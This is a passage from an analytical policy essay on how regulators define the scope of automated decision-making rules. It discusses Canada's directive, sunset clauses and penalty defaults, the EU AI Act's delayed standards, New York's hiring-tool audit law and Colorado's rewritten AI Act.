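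Officials later added worked examples in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to the guide, the directive covers software that screens résumés and a program that summarises a client's file for an official. It does not cover spam filters, calculations from published prices, or a check that an applicant is 18 when the regulations clearly require it. The directive can cover even a simple system if people used their own judgment to devise its rules, so it would probably cover the old points formula for housing that the EU definition might miss.

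The directive then sorts the systems it covers into four levels. A department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about its measures to reduce risk, worth up to 75. If it earns at least 80% of the points for those measures, it deducts 15% from its risk score, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Scores up to 25% put a system in Level I, up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV.

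Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk:

90 / 169 ≈ 53%, which is Level III

If the department scores 60 of the 75 points for its precautions, exactly 80%, the result becomes

(90 × 0.85) / 169 ≈ 45%, which is Level II

A few points can decide whether a person must make the final decision, as at Level III, or the system may make it alone, as at Level II. The department answers the questions about its own system, and the instructions tell it to choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know an answer. Not knowing the answer to a risk question therefore keeps the system's risk score down.

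Periodic reviews have changed the directive's scope slowly.

| Review | Effect on scope |
|---|---|
| First, 2020–21 | None to speak of; it mainly clarified the existing requirements |
| Second, 2021–22 | None; it led to guidelines on interpretation |
| Third, 2022–23 | Added internal services, such as hiring, performance management and security screening |
| Fourth, 2024–25 | Proposed adding agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General |

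The third review responded to particular cases. Officials had learned that parts of the government were using AI to hire staff, and ministers' offices, academics and journalists had questioned why the directive did not protect public servants. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff consultation paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, recommended extending it to cover them. The extension took effect on 25 April 2023, and existing systems had a year to meet the new requirements (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023).

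The same amendments changed the interval between reviews from six months to two years. Reviews had already fallen well behind the six-month schedule, with only four in six years. The longer interval gives departments time to apply one version before the next is issued, and the government's chief information officer can still ask for an extra review.

The proposal on agents of Parliament comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The June 2025 scope guide no longer lists those offices as excluded, which suggests the government adopted the proposal. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI rules, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive.

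At first, departments published few impact assessments under the directive, only five by its third review. Bitar and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off date, the pandemic and perhaps a lack of awareness. The cut-off still exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them, so some of the oldest programs may never receive an assessment. The directive also excludes the tax agency and national security systems.

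In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of more than 400 AI uses, including early research projects (The Canadian Press' *Ottawa launches public registry listing more than 400 federal AI projects* (2025)). According to Scassa in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the government issued it as a rough first version and asked the public what the finished one should contain. Many of the listed uses don't involve decisions about anyone's rights, but outsiders can search the register for cases that the next review might add.

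### Outer space without a lower edge

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed not to claim territory in space or put nuclear weapons in orbit, and accepted responsibility for what their companies do in space. More than 110 states have joined the treaty, although it doesn't define where space begins.

The omission did little harm because a wide gap separated the clear cases. Airliners fly at about 11 kilometres, and satellites seldom orbit below 150, so a line anywhere between them would have sorted nearly every craft of the 1960s the same way. Software has no such gap, because there are tools of every degree of complexity between a spreadsheet sum and a large language model, and many of them affect people's lives.

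The missing boundary has still caused problems. A country controls the airspace above it but has no such rights in space, so the status of a tourist rocket that climbs to 90 kilometres and falls back is uncertain. Disputes have also arisen much higher up. In 1976 several countries on the equator claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays over one spot on the ground. In May 2025 one delegation was still asking others to respect states' "sovereign rights" over that orbit, according to a UN report on its space committee's legal subcommittee.

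The subcommittee has also spent time on the question, which was still on its agenda at that session. Some delegations said that the lack of a definition had caused no legal uncertainty and that trying to write one could complicate existing activities. Others thought that slow progress was no reason to stop. Some wanted to remove the item altogether, and one argument for moving on was that it would free up the subcommittee's time. But the item is one of many on a long agenda. Delegates at the same session also worked on space debris, small satellites and mining on the Moon, so the boundary dispute has taken some of their time without stopping their other work.

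### Terrorism treaties without a definition of terrorism

The UN General Assembly has discussed international terrorism since 1972, but its members could not agree on what the term covered, mainly because some wanted to exclude armed struggles against colonial rule or foreign occupation. States did conclude treaties on particular acts. The 1970 treaty on hijacking covers anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes it by force or threat. A court applying it does not need to decide whether the hijacker is a terrorist or a freedom fighter. States that joined had to make the act a serious crime and either prosecute suspects or extradite them.

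In 1996 the General Assembly turned this approach into a programme when it asked a committee to write a treaty on terrorist bombings, then one on nuclear terrorism, and after that to consider a comprehensive framework (United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 75th session*). States adopted the bombing treaty in 1997. According to a United Nations summary, Uganda's delegate was "frankly frustrated" in October 2004 that the nuclear and comprehensive drafts were both "going nowhere". States adopted the nuclear treaty in April 2005 but have still not adopted the comprehensive one.

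The 1999 treaty on financing terrorism was harder to draft, because sending money looks the same whatever it pays for. The treaty combines a list with a general clause. The list, in an annex, names nine earlier treaties, and states can add later ones by a set procedure. Funding any act that is an offence under a listed treaty is covered. The general clause covers funding for other acts intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. This comes close to the missing definition of terrorism. States could accept it in a treaty about money, though some attached declarations that excluded struggles for self-determination.

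This history suggests that the main difficulty was disagreement over which violence counts as terrorism, rather than the wording of a definition. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 80th session* shows that in autumn 2025 some delegations were still distinguishing terrorism from struggles against foreign occupation, while others condemned terrorism by states. A working group on the comprehensive convention met twice that season, and the General Assembly recommended another for 2026. The treaties on particular acts succeeded because states could agree to them without resolving that disagreement.

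The lack of a general definition had its most serious effect after the attacks of September 2001. The UN Security Council required every state to make terrorist acts a crime but did not define them, so each government wrote its own version. UN human rights experts have since complained that some of these laws are broad enough to use against protesters and political opponents. The separate treaties also mostly respond to harms that had already happened, as the one on hijacking did after a wave of hijackings. An attack by a newer method, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, may fall outside all of them.

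## Deadlines, sunset clauses and fallback rules

States have been able to leave the comprehensive terrorism convention unfinished for decades because they face no consequences for doing so. How well a deadline would remedy this depends on what happens when it passes. New York's task force had a deadline, but city agencies could use their software as freely after it as before.

### What can expire

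A sunset clause can end an oversight body or a rule, while a deadline for agreeing on a definition ends only the members' time to choose the wording themselves. The difference matters a lot to a member who gains from delay.

If the body expires, that member gets its way by waiting. The software company in the earlier bargaining example spends €90,000 on 18 months of meetings, the body closes, and the company never has to comply. This is less certain if the term is renewable, because the meetings may continue, as they will for the United Nations weapons group after its three-year mandate. But even with an extension, a member loses little by waiting if no new rule applies in the meantime.

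An expiry date on a rule helps the rule's opponents. In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Opponents never had to win a vote to repeal the ban, because it lapsed in September 2004 when Congress failed to renew it. An expiry date on an exemption has the opposite effect. A company with a two-year exemption for small tools has to persuade somebody to extend it before the two years are up.

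The effect of a deadline for agreeing on a definition depends on the fallback rule. If no rule applies after the deadline, a company can stall until it passes, just as it would stall until the oversight body closes. If a rule the company dislikes would apply, it has a reason to agree on a definition before the deadline.

### Penalty defaults

When a contract leaves a gap, courts often fall back on the term that most people in the parties' position would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that lawmakers should sometimes choose a rule the parties would not want. This "penalty default," as they called it, gives the parties a reason to write their own term, and they often have to reveal information to do so.

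American sales law has different fallback rules for price and quantity. If a buyer and a seller forget to agree on a price, a court can supply a reasonable one. If they forget the quantity, the court will not enforce the contract, so in effect the quantity is zero. Hardly anyone wants a contract that can't be enforced, so people write the quantity down, which takes them far less effort than it would take a court to work it out.

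Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that the standard examples of penalty defaults have other explanations. His objection concerns existing contract law, so legislators designing an oversight body can adopt a penalty default even if he is right. Penalty defaults suit boundary disputes because companies know much more about their own products than the body's other members do. A company facing a broad fallback has a reason to explain which of its tools are harmless.

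In the earlier example, the broad definition costs the company €100,000 a month, the narrow one €20,000 and the meetings €5,000. Over 36 months, its total costs under three fallbacks would be as follows.

| If the members have not agreed | The company never agrees | It accepts the narrow definition at once | It accepts the narrow definition at the end of month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule ever applies | €90,000 | €720,000 | €450,000 |
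| The broad definition applies from month 19 | €1,890,000 | €720,000 | €450,000 |
| The broad definition applies from month 1 | €3,690,000 | €720,000 | €2,250,000 |

If the broad definition applies from month 19, holding out to the end costs €1.89 million. The most the company should accept in compliance costs therefore rises from €2,500 a month, the limit with no fallback, to

€1,890,000 / 36 = €52,500 a month

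The narrow definition costs much less than that, but the company still does best to accept it on the last day, since waiting saves €270,000. In laboratory experiments described in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth and colleagues found that many pairs of bargainers agreed only in the final seconds. Applying the broad definition from the first month removes the reason to wait, because each month of objecting then costs the company €85,000 more than the narrow definition would.

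However, the other four members want the broad definition. If it is also the fallback, they can get it by refusing every compromise, so the incentive to stall moves to them. A fallback works on a committee only if every member with a veto would rather settle than accept the fallback. Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, may meet that condition. Each side submits a definition, and an outsider must choose one of the two without changing it, so a side that submits an extreme text is likely to lose outright.

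Even a fallback that everybody dislikes can fail to force an agreement. In August 2011 the US Congress gave a committee of 12 members, six from each party, until 23 November to agree on how to reduce deficits by at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If they didn't, automatic cuts would fall equally on defence and other spending, so that both parties would suffer. The committee gave up two days before the deadline. The cuts would not start until January 2013, after an election, and the members knew that Congress could change them. Congress later postponed the cuts by two months and then softened them.

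### What happened to bodies with an expiry date

Supporters of sunset clauses expected them to make governments check whether a body was still useful. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a US federal advisory committee ends after two years unless the government renews it or a law gives it a different term. Renewal takes little more than a new charter, a short document describing the committee's purpose and expected costs.

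Committees accumulated despite the two-year limit. In February 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to close at least a third of the committees that no law required. Congress's audit office counted about 1,300 committees that year and fewer than 1,000 in 1997. President Trump gave a similar order in 2019. Both presidents evidently had plenty to cut, although a quota can also close useful committees.

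Colorado passed the first general US sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Under these laws, an agency would typically close on a fixed date unless the legislature voted to keep it after a staff review. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws, according to Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the states' experience.

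Texas kept its sunset law and reviews most agencies roughly every 12 years. A commission made up mostly of legislators holds hearings on a published staff report and recommends changes. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 90 agencies and moved the work of about 50 of them elsewhere. Most agencies it reviewed survived, often with changes to how they operate.

Many state sunset laws covered the boards that license occupations, but few of those occupations lost their licensing rules. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, 2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state stopped licensing an occupation.

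An expiry date can also give legislators something to bargain over. In 2019 Texas legislators disagreed about whether another agency should regulate plumbers, and the bill to continue the state's plumbing board failed. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board open for about two more years using emergency powers he held because of a 2017 hurricane.

Sunset clauses have a similar record. In 2001 Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two let the government obtain business records. By the time it came up for renewal in 2015, the public had learned that officials were using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection. The expiry date mattered because legislators had new information and enough of them wanted to act on it.

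This evidence doesn't show how many bodies would have closed without a sunset clause. But renewal was the usual result, and the Texas system changed more than the federal one because reviewers had to examine each agency before its sunset date. An AI advisory group that spent its first two years on a definition would probably be renewed for two more. Renewal would be a better test if outsiders first had to publish an account of what the group had inspected or recommended.

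### The fallback in Article 41

The EU's AI Act includes a fallback for late standards. Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own technical requirements, known as common specifications. It can do so only if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights, or did not follow the request. It must also have cited no suitable standard in the Official Journal and not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 41*.

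A company that follows common specifications gets a presumption of conformity, as it would from a harmonised standard. A company that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications.

This resembles a penalty default, since the companies on the standards committee would presumably rather help write the requirements than receive them from officials. According to the European Parliament's timetable briefing, the committee missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one in August. Those delays gave the Commission grounds to consider using the fallback.

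The Commission never used the fallback to put pressure on the committee. *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Kroet, 2025) reported that a spokesperson mentioned possible "alternative solutions" in April 2025. By October, officials were telling EU lawmakers that they had too little time and too few resources to write common specifications, according to *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In January 2026 the Commission was planning non-binding guidelines instead, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. When legislators changed the Act's timetable in July 2026, they listed common specifications among the things that were late.

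The timing further weakened the threat. Article 41 took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41*. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start that same day, so companies could not have had the specifications in advance. The phrase "reasonable period" also helps a late committee, because the Commission has a reason to wait if the committee credibly promises to finish soon.

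The content of the common specifications would have caused further problems. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's trade board, points out that World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards. But ISO and IEC standards are copyrighted, and it is unclear whether the Commission could make specifications based on them freely available. If it left those standards out, European requirements might diverge from those elsewhere.

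These are good reasons not to write common specifications in a hurry. They also explain why the fallback put so little pressure on the committee. Officials who lacked the staff to write requirements on ten technical subjects could not credibly threaten to do it. Even a credible threat might not have helped much, because a late law and a shortage of experts also delayed the standards.

### The high-risk guidelines

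The European Commission missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which uses count as high-risk. Companies needed the guidelines to decide, for example, whether software that sorts job applications by title qualifies for an exemption.

Just before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told members of the European Parliament that the standards were not ready and that the proposed postponement would allow more time for standards, specifications or guidelines. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the Commission was still working through months of feedback and planned a draft by the end of February. It missed that date too. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* (2026) had already called an earlier delay a second missed deadline.

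The Commission published the draft for public consultation on 19 May, 106 days late, according to IAPP. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence how regulators classify systems. Under the original start date, companies would have had 75 days to prepare with only a draft to go by. But by 19 May they had good reason to expect more time. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had provisionally agreed on the postponement on 7 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026).

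Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, told Andrews that these guidelines had been the one thing fixed from the beginning. She thought the delay undermined confidence in the law and made the Commission look more interested in changing the rules than in meeting them. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that companies should get the same extra time that policymakers had given themselves.

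Legislators set no consequence for missing the deadline. They could have barred regulators, until the guidelines appeared, from fining a company for a classification it had made and documented in good faith. Every month of delay would then have limited the power of the Commission and national authorities to enforce the law. The rule would also have given careless companies some protection, so it would have needed an end date.

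The amended law sets more deadlines of this kind. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reprint of the legislators' reasons, gives deadlines of 1 August 2027 for guidance on AI in regulated products and 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after their release. Denmark had wanted guidance at least six months before the corresponding rules applied, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). If the Commission is on time, product makers will get their guidance about a year before their rules apply, but providers of stand-alone systems will get the monitoring guidance only three months before theirs. The recitals mention no penalty if the Commission is late again.

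### A conditional date or a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties by linking their start date to the availability of standards or other help with compliance. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025) describes this mechanism. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dropped the link.

| | Commission's proposal | Final regulation |
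|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses | Six months after the Commission confirms that adequate support exists, or 2 December 2027 if that is earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 12 months after that confirmation, or 2 August 2028 if that is earlier | 2 August 2028 |
| Effect of late standards on the start date | May delay it, up to the final date | None |

Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that support was ready, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started on 1 June 2027. Confirmation three months later would have moved the start to 1 September 2027. A company that wanted to postpone its duties could therefore have benefited from slow work on the standards, although delaying confirmation beyond 2 June 2027 would not have postponed the start any further.

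*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

The proposal gave the standards committee only partial control of the date. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* stresses that the trigger was a Commission decision, not the availability of standards. If the committee stalled, the Commission could have relied on guidelines or common specifications. But it was already behind with its guidelines and had no plans for specifications, so the date would still have depended heavily on the committee's progress.

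Companies were divided over the link. According to Niestadt, two telecommunications associations wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, also wanted to keep the link, which makes sense for small firms that can't afford to design their own method of compliance. The lobby group CCIA preferred fixed dates. So did Denmark and Ireland, and the Parliament's committees wanted them for predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

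With a fixed date, delays in writing a standard once again do not postpone anyone's duties. But legislators chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so the duties will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

The fixed date works only if companies believe it, and legislators have just moved an earlier fixed date partly because standards were late. Suppose the company in the bargaining example expects one of two outcomes if a standard is late again. Legislators may postpone its duties for another year, which saves it 12 × €20,000 = €240,000. Or they may keep the date, and the company has to spend an extra €160,000 to comply without a standard. If p is the probability of another postponement, the company gains from a late standard when

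p × €240,000 > (1 − p) × €160,000

which means when p is above 0.4. There is no public evidence that members of the standards committee reasoned like this. Still, a second postponement would make the next fixed date harder to believe.

Providers have more to gain from delay because the Act exempts systems already on the market when its duties start. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, one unit lawfully sold before then is enough to exempt later units of the same design. The extra 16 months for stand-alone systems therefore postpone the duties for some products and may remove them for others.

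Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU had only given itself more time. Raposo considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and wanted legislators to change them. People who support the requirements can still accept the narrower point that postponing a deadline does not produce any standards.

In the case of the postponement itself, a disliked fallback gave legislators a strong reason to finish on time. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree, the original duties would have applied on 2 August 2026 with no harmonised standards available. Finland warned the other governments that adding new bans to the proposal would delay its adoption until closer to August. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the deadline and 250 days after the Commission's proposal.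 The original Act had taken about three years, though it was a much larger law.

### Rushed texts

Critics of deadlines worry that members who run out of time will agree on something vague or careless. Research on medicines gives this some support. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a US regulatory deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The Food and Drug Administration disputed the analysis. According to CMS, an international law firm, some drafters in Europe made a similar complaint about the faster procedure for AI standards, which can skip a final vote. They thought it was likely to seriously harm standardisation.

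An oversight body with 18 months could set a three-month deadline for agreeing on a definition, with a fallback if members miss it, and keep the other 15 months for inspections and recommendations. The definition might be rough, but members could correct it on a set review date, using real cases. A single deadline at the end of the mandate is riskier because a long argument over the definition leaves only the last few weeks for the substantive work.

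More time doesn't guarantee a precise text, as the members of New York's task force found. A vague compromise may reflect a real disagreement that another six months wouldn't settle. In that case, a vote or an arbitrator would help more than an extension.

Patience is easier to justify for a harmonised standard than for advice that a government can ignore, because companies could rely on a flawed test in the standard.

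### Who writes the fallback

Fallback rules can also move decisions from a committee or a legislature to the executive. Common specifications would let the Commission write requirements that Parliament and the Council had expected a broad committee to develop. The Commission's original timetable proposal would have gone further by letting it decide when part of a law started to apply. In December 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council asked member states whether they wanted a stronger role in that decision or a date that did not depend on the Commission's decision.

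The Act partly limits the Commission's power over common specifications. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, put the text to a committee of member states, and let a recognised standard replace the specifications when one appears. These checks reduce the risk of arbitrary requirements, but they take time, which makes the specifications less useful in an emergency.

Legislators can avoid most of this transfer by choosing the fallback themselves. They could write a broad definition into the law that creates the body and let the body's members replace that definition by agreement. The executive would then have no extra discretion, and everybody would know which definition applied if the members failed to agree. But legislators would have to settle on at least a rough definition before the body first met. If they created the body because they couldn't agree on one, they may find it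 just as hard to agree on the fallback.

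## When a narrow definition leaves little to oversee

Provisional definitions, staged scope and fallback rules help a body start work before it has settled exactly what it covers. For some laws, though, a longer argument about the wording may be worth the delay. A company that risks a fine needs to know in advance whether the law applies to it, and American courts can strike down a law with penalties if ordinary people would have to guess what it forbids. Companies also build their records, contracts and software around the first wording they get. If that wording leaves out a harmful product, its maker has no reason to come forward and the people it harms may never hear of the product, so the body may have little to oversee.

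New York City's law on hiring algorithms took effect with a narrow definition, and few employers visibly followed it. Colorado legislators replaced their state's broader 2024 AI law before it took effect, after two years of argument over what it should cover and require.

### New York's rule on hiring tools

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, two years after the city's task force on automated decision systems closed without agreeing on what such a system was. Under the law, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

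For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.84. In federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

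The law applies only if an employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and the department had to define that phrase. Its first draft, in September 2022, covered a tool whose output determined the decision or one used to "modify a conclusion derived from other factors", according to SHRM's *New York City Proposes Rules*, an article from an association of human resources managers. After hearing from employers, software makers and campaigners, the department changed the definition in December "to ensure it is focused", according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). An employer now had to use the tool to "overrule" the conclusion rather than just modify it.

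The final rule of April 2023 widened the technical half of the definition by dropping a requirement about how developers refine a tool. But it kept the narrow wording about use, as the law firm Proskauer pointed out. An employer needs an audit in three situations:

- It relies only on the tool's score, ranking or other simple output.
- It gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

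Suppose an employer scores two applicants on three criteria (the numbers are invented).

| Criterion | Weight | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software score | 30% | 90 | 50 |
| Interview | 35% | 70 | 78 |
| Work sample | 35% | 70 | 78 |
| Total | | 76.0 | 69.6 |

Applicant A gets the job, though B would have won by 78 to 70 without the software. The employer can still argue that it needs no audit, because the software counts for less than the interview. Although the software's score reversed the result, the employer can say that the third situation doesn't apply either, because it added up all three scores at once and never reached an earlier conclusion to overrule. If it raised the software's weight to 36% and gave the other two criteria 32% each, it would clearly need an audit.

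The rule still covers some important tools. In the department's example, an employer that uses software to screen résumés and schedule interviews needs an audit, even though people make the final choice.

Employers also had practical reasons to want light rules. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, about 29 per post, and needed data analytics to process them. It worried most that the notice period would delay hiring, according to the comments on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page.

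### Employers who classify themselves

Each employer decides whether its own tool meets the definition and does not have to tell the city why. The law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's reasons. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives a tool. Because the definition depends on that weight, two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the required documents in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers chose 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly firms that had hired Cornell University students. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

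The study found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. If none of the remaining 373 used a tool that met the definition, every employer that needed to post an audit had done so. If all of them used one, the share that had done so was

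18 / 391 ≈ 0.05

The results are therefore consistent with any compliance rate from 5% to 100%. The researchers call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for a missing document, which have different legal consequences under the city's rule.

| Why a student might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the definition |
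| It has decided that its tool falls outside the definition | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because it must display the results clearly |

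Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That is a small group, and many of the 23 may have been right. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Another had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool did not meet the definition.

The definition was only part of the problem. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, so its lawyers may prefer to risk a city fine. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although the auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that.

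### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in audits posted by 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

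The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool that the employer has decided not to disclose. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), puts the number of complaints received at two in two years.

Even careful reviews of those 32 companies would have missed much of the problem, because all of them had published audits and so most had presumably accepted that the law applied to them. To find employers that had wrongly decided it didn't apply to them, the department would have had to investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to do this, but the comptroller's staff concluded that the law does allow the department to look for violations without a complaint, and that the department rarely did.

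The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and stronger reviews. But it declined to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller's staff had identified. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is less convincing, because a lack of evidence shows very little under this law.

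The city has since strengthened the department. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded its budget and staff. The department also has a new Research and Analytics Division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In September the council's speaker, Julie Menin, proposed bills that would require outside validation of AI systems sold in the city and let people sue AI companies in some cases, according to Gioino's *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (2026).

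None of this changes the three situations in which an employer needs an audit. The department's page on the law, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no newer rule in August 2026. Better enforcement could catch employers that misapply the definition, but it can't affect the employer in the example, which correctly gives its software a weight of 30%.

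### Colorado's three disputed terms

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. It would require companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and many of them to carry out regular impact assessments. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one.

A "consequential decision" was one that significantly affected someone's access to things such as a job, housing or health care. People could disagree about its limits, such as whether it included choosing who sees a job advertisement. "Substantial factor" covered output that helped with the decision and could change its outcome, so the software with a 30% weight would have qualified. "Algorithmic discrimination" meant, roughly, unlawful differences in how a system treated or affected protected groups.

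Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it. He asked legislators to refine "algorithmic discrimination" and "consequential decisions" before the law was due to take effect in February 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado's AI Task Force Warns of Compliance Challenges*.

A task force of 26 people, including legislators, company representatives, campaigners and academics, met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. It did not try to agree on every definition. In its Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), it sorted the proposed changes into four groups:

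- Members seemed to agree on a handful of "relatively minor" changes, which the report does not name.
- They accepted that some concerns were valid but needed more time to work out the details.
- Some changes depended on what happened to other parts of the law.
- On the rest, they firmly disagreed, sometimes about whether to change anything at all.

The three disputed terms ended up in three different groups.

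| Term | Task force's view, February 2025 | What legislators did in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Consequential decision" | Agreement achievable with more time | Kept it as a central term |
| "Algorithmic discrimination" | Depends on what companies must do to prevent it | Removed the duty to prevent it |
| "Substantial factor" | Firm disagreement | Replaced this test with "materially influence" |

The third group is the most useful part of the exercise because it suggests that changing a duty could do more to end a dispute than redrafting the definition. Members saw little point in settling what discrimination meant until they knew what companies would have to do about it. They also noted that a dispute over "intentional and substantial modification", the kind of change to a system that triggers a new assessment, might disappear if companies made assessments at fixed intervals.

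Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement from the privacy group EPIC. Legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and according to Gioino, Colorado was the first target of a Justice Department task force created to sue states over their AI laws. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026.

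Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. Both chambers passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. The law covers technology that processes personal data and produces output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone, but excludes tools such as calculators and databases. If that output materially influences a consequential decision, companies must meet transparency and documentation requirements, and the person affected has certain rights. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

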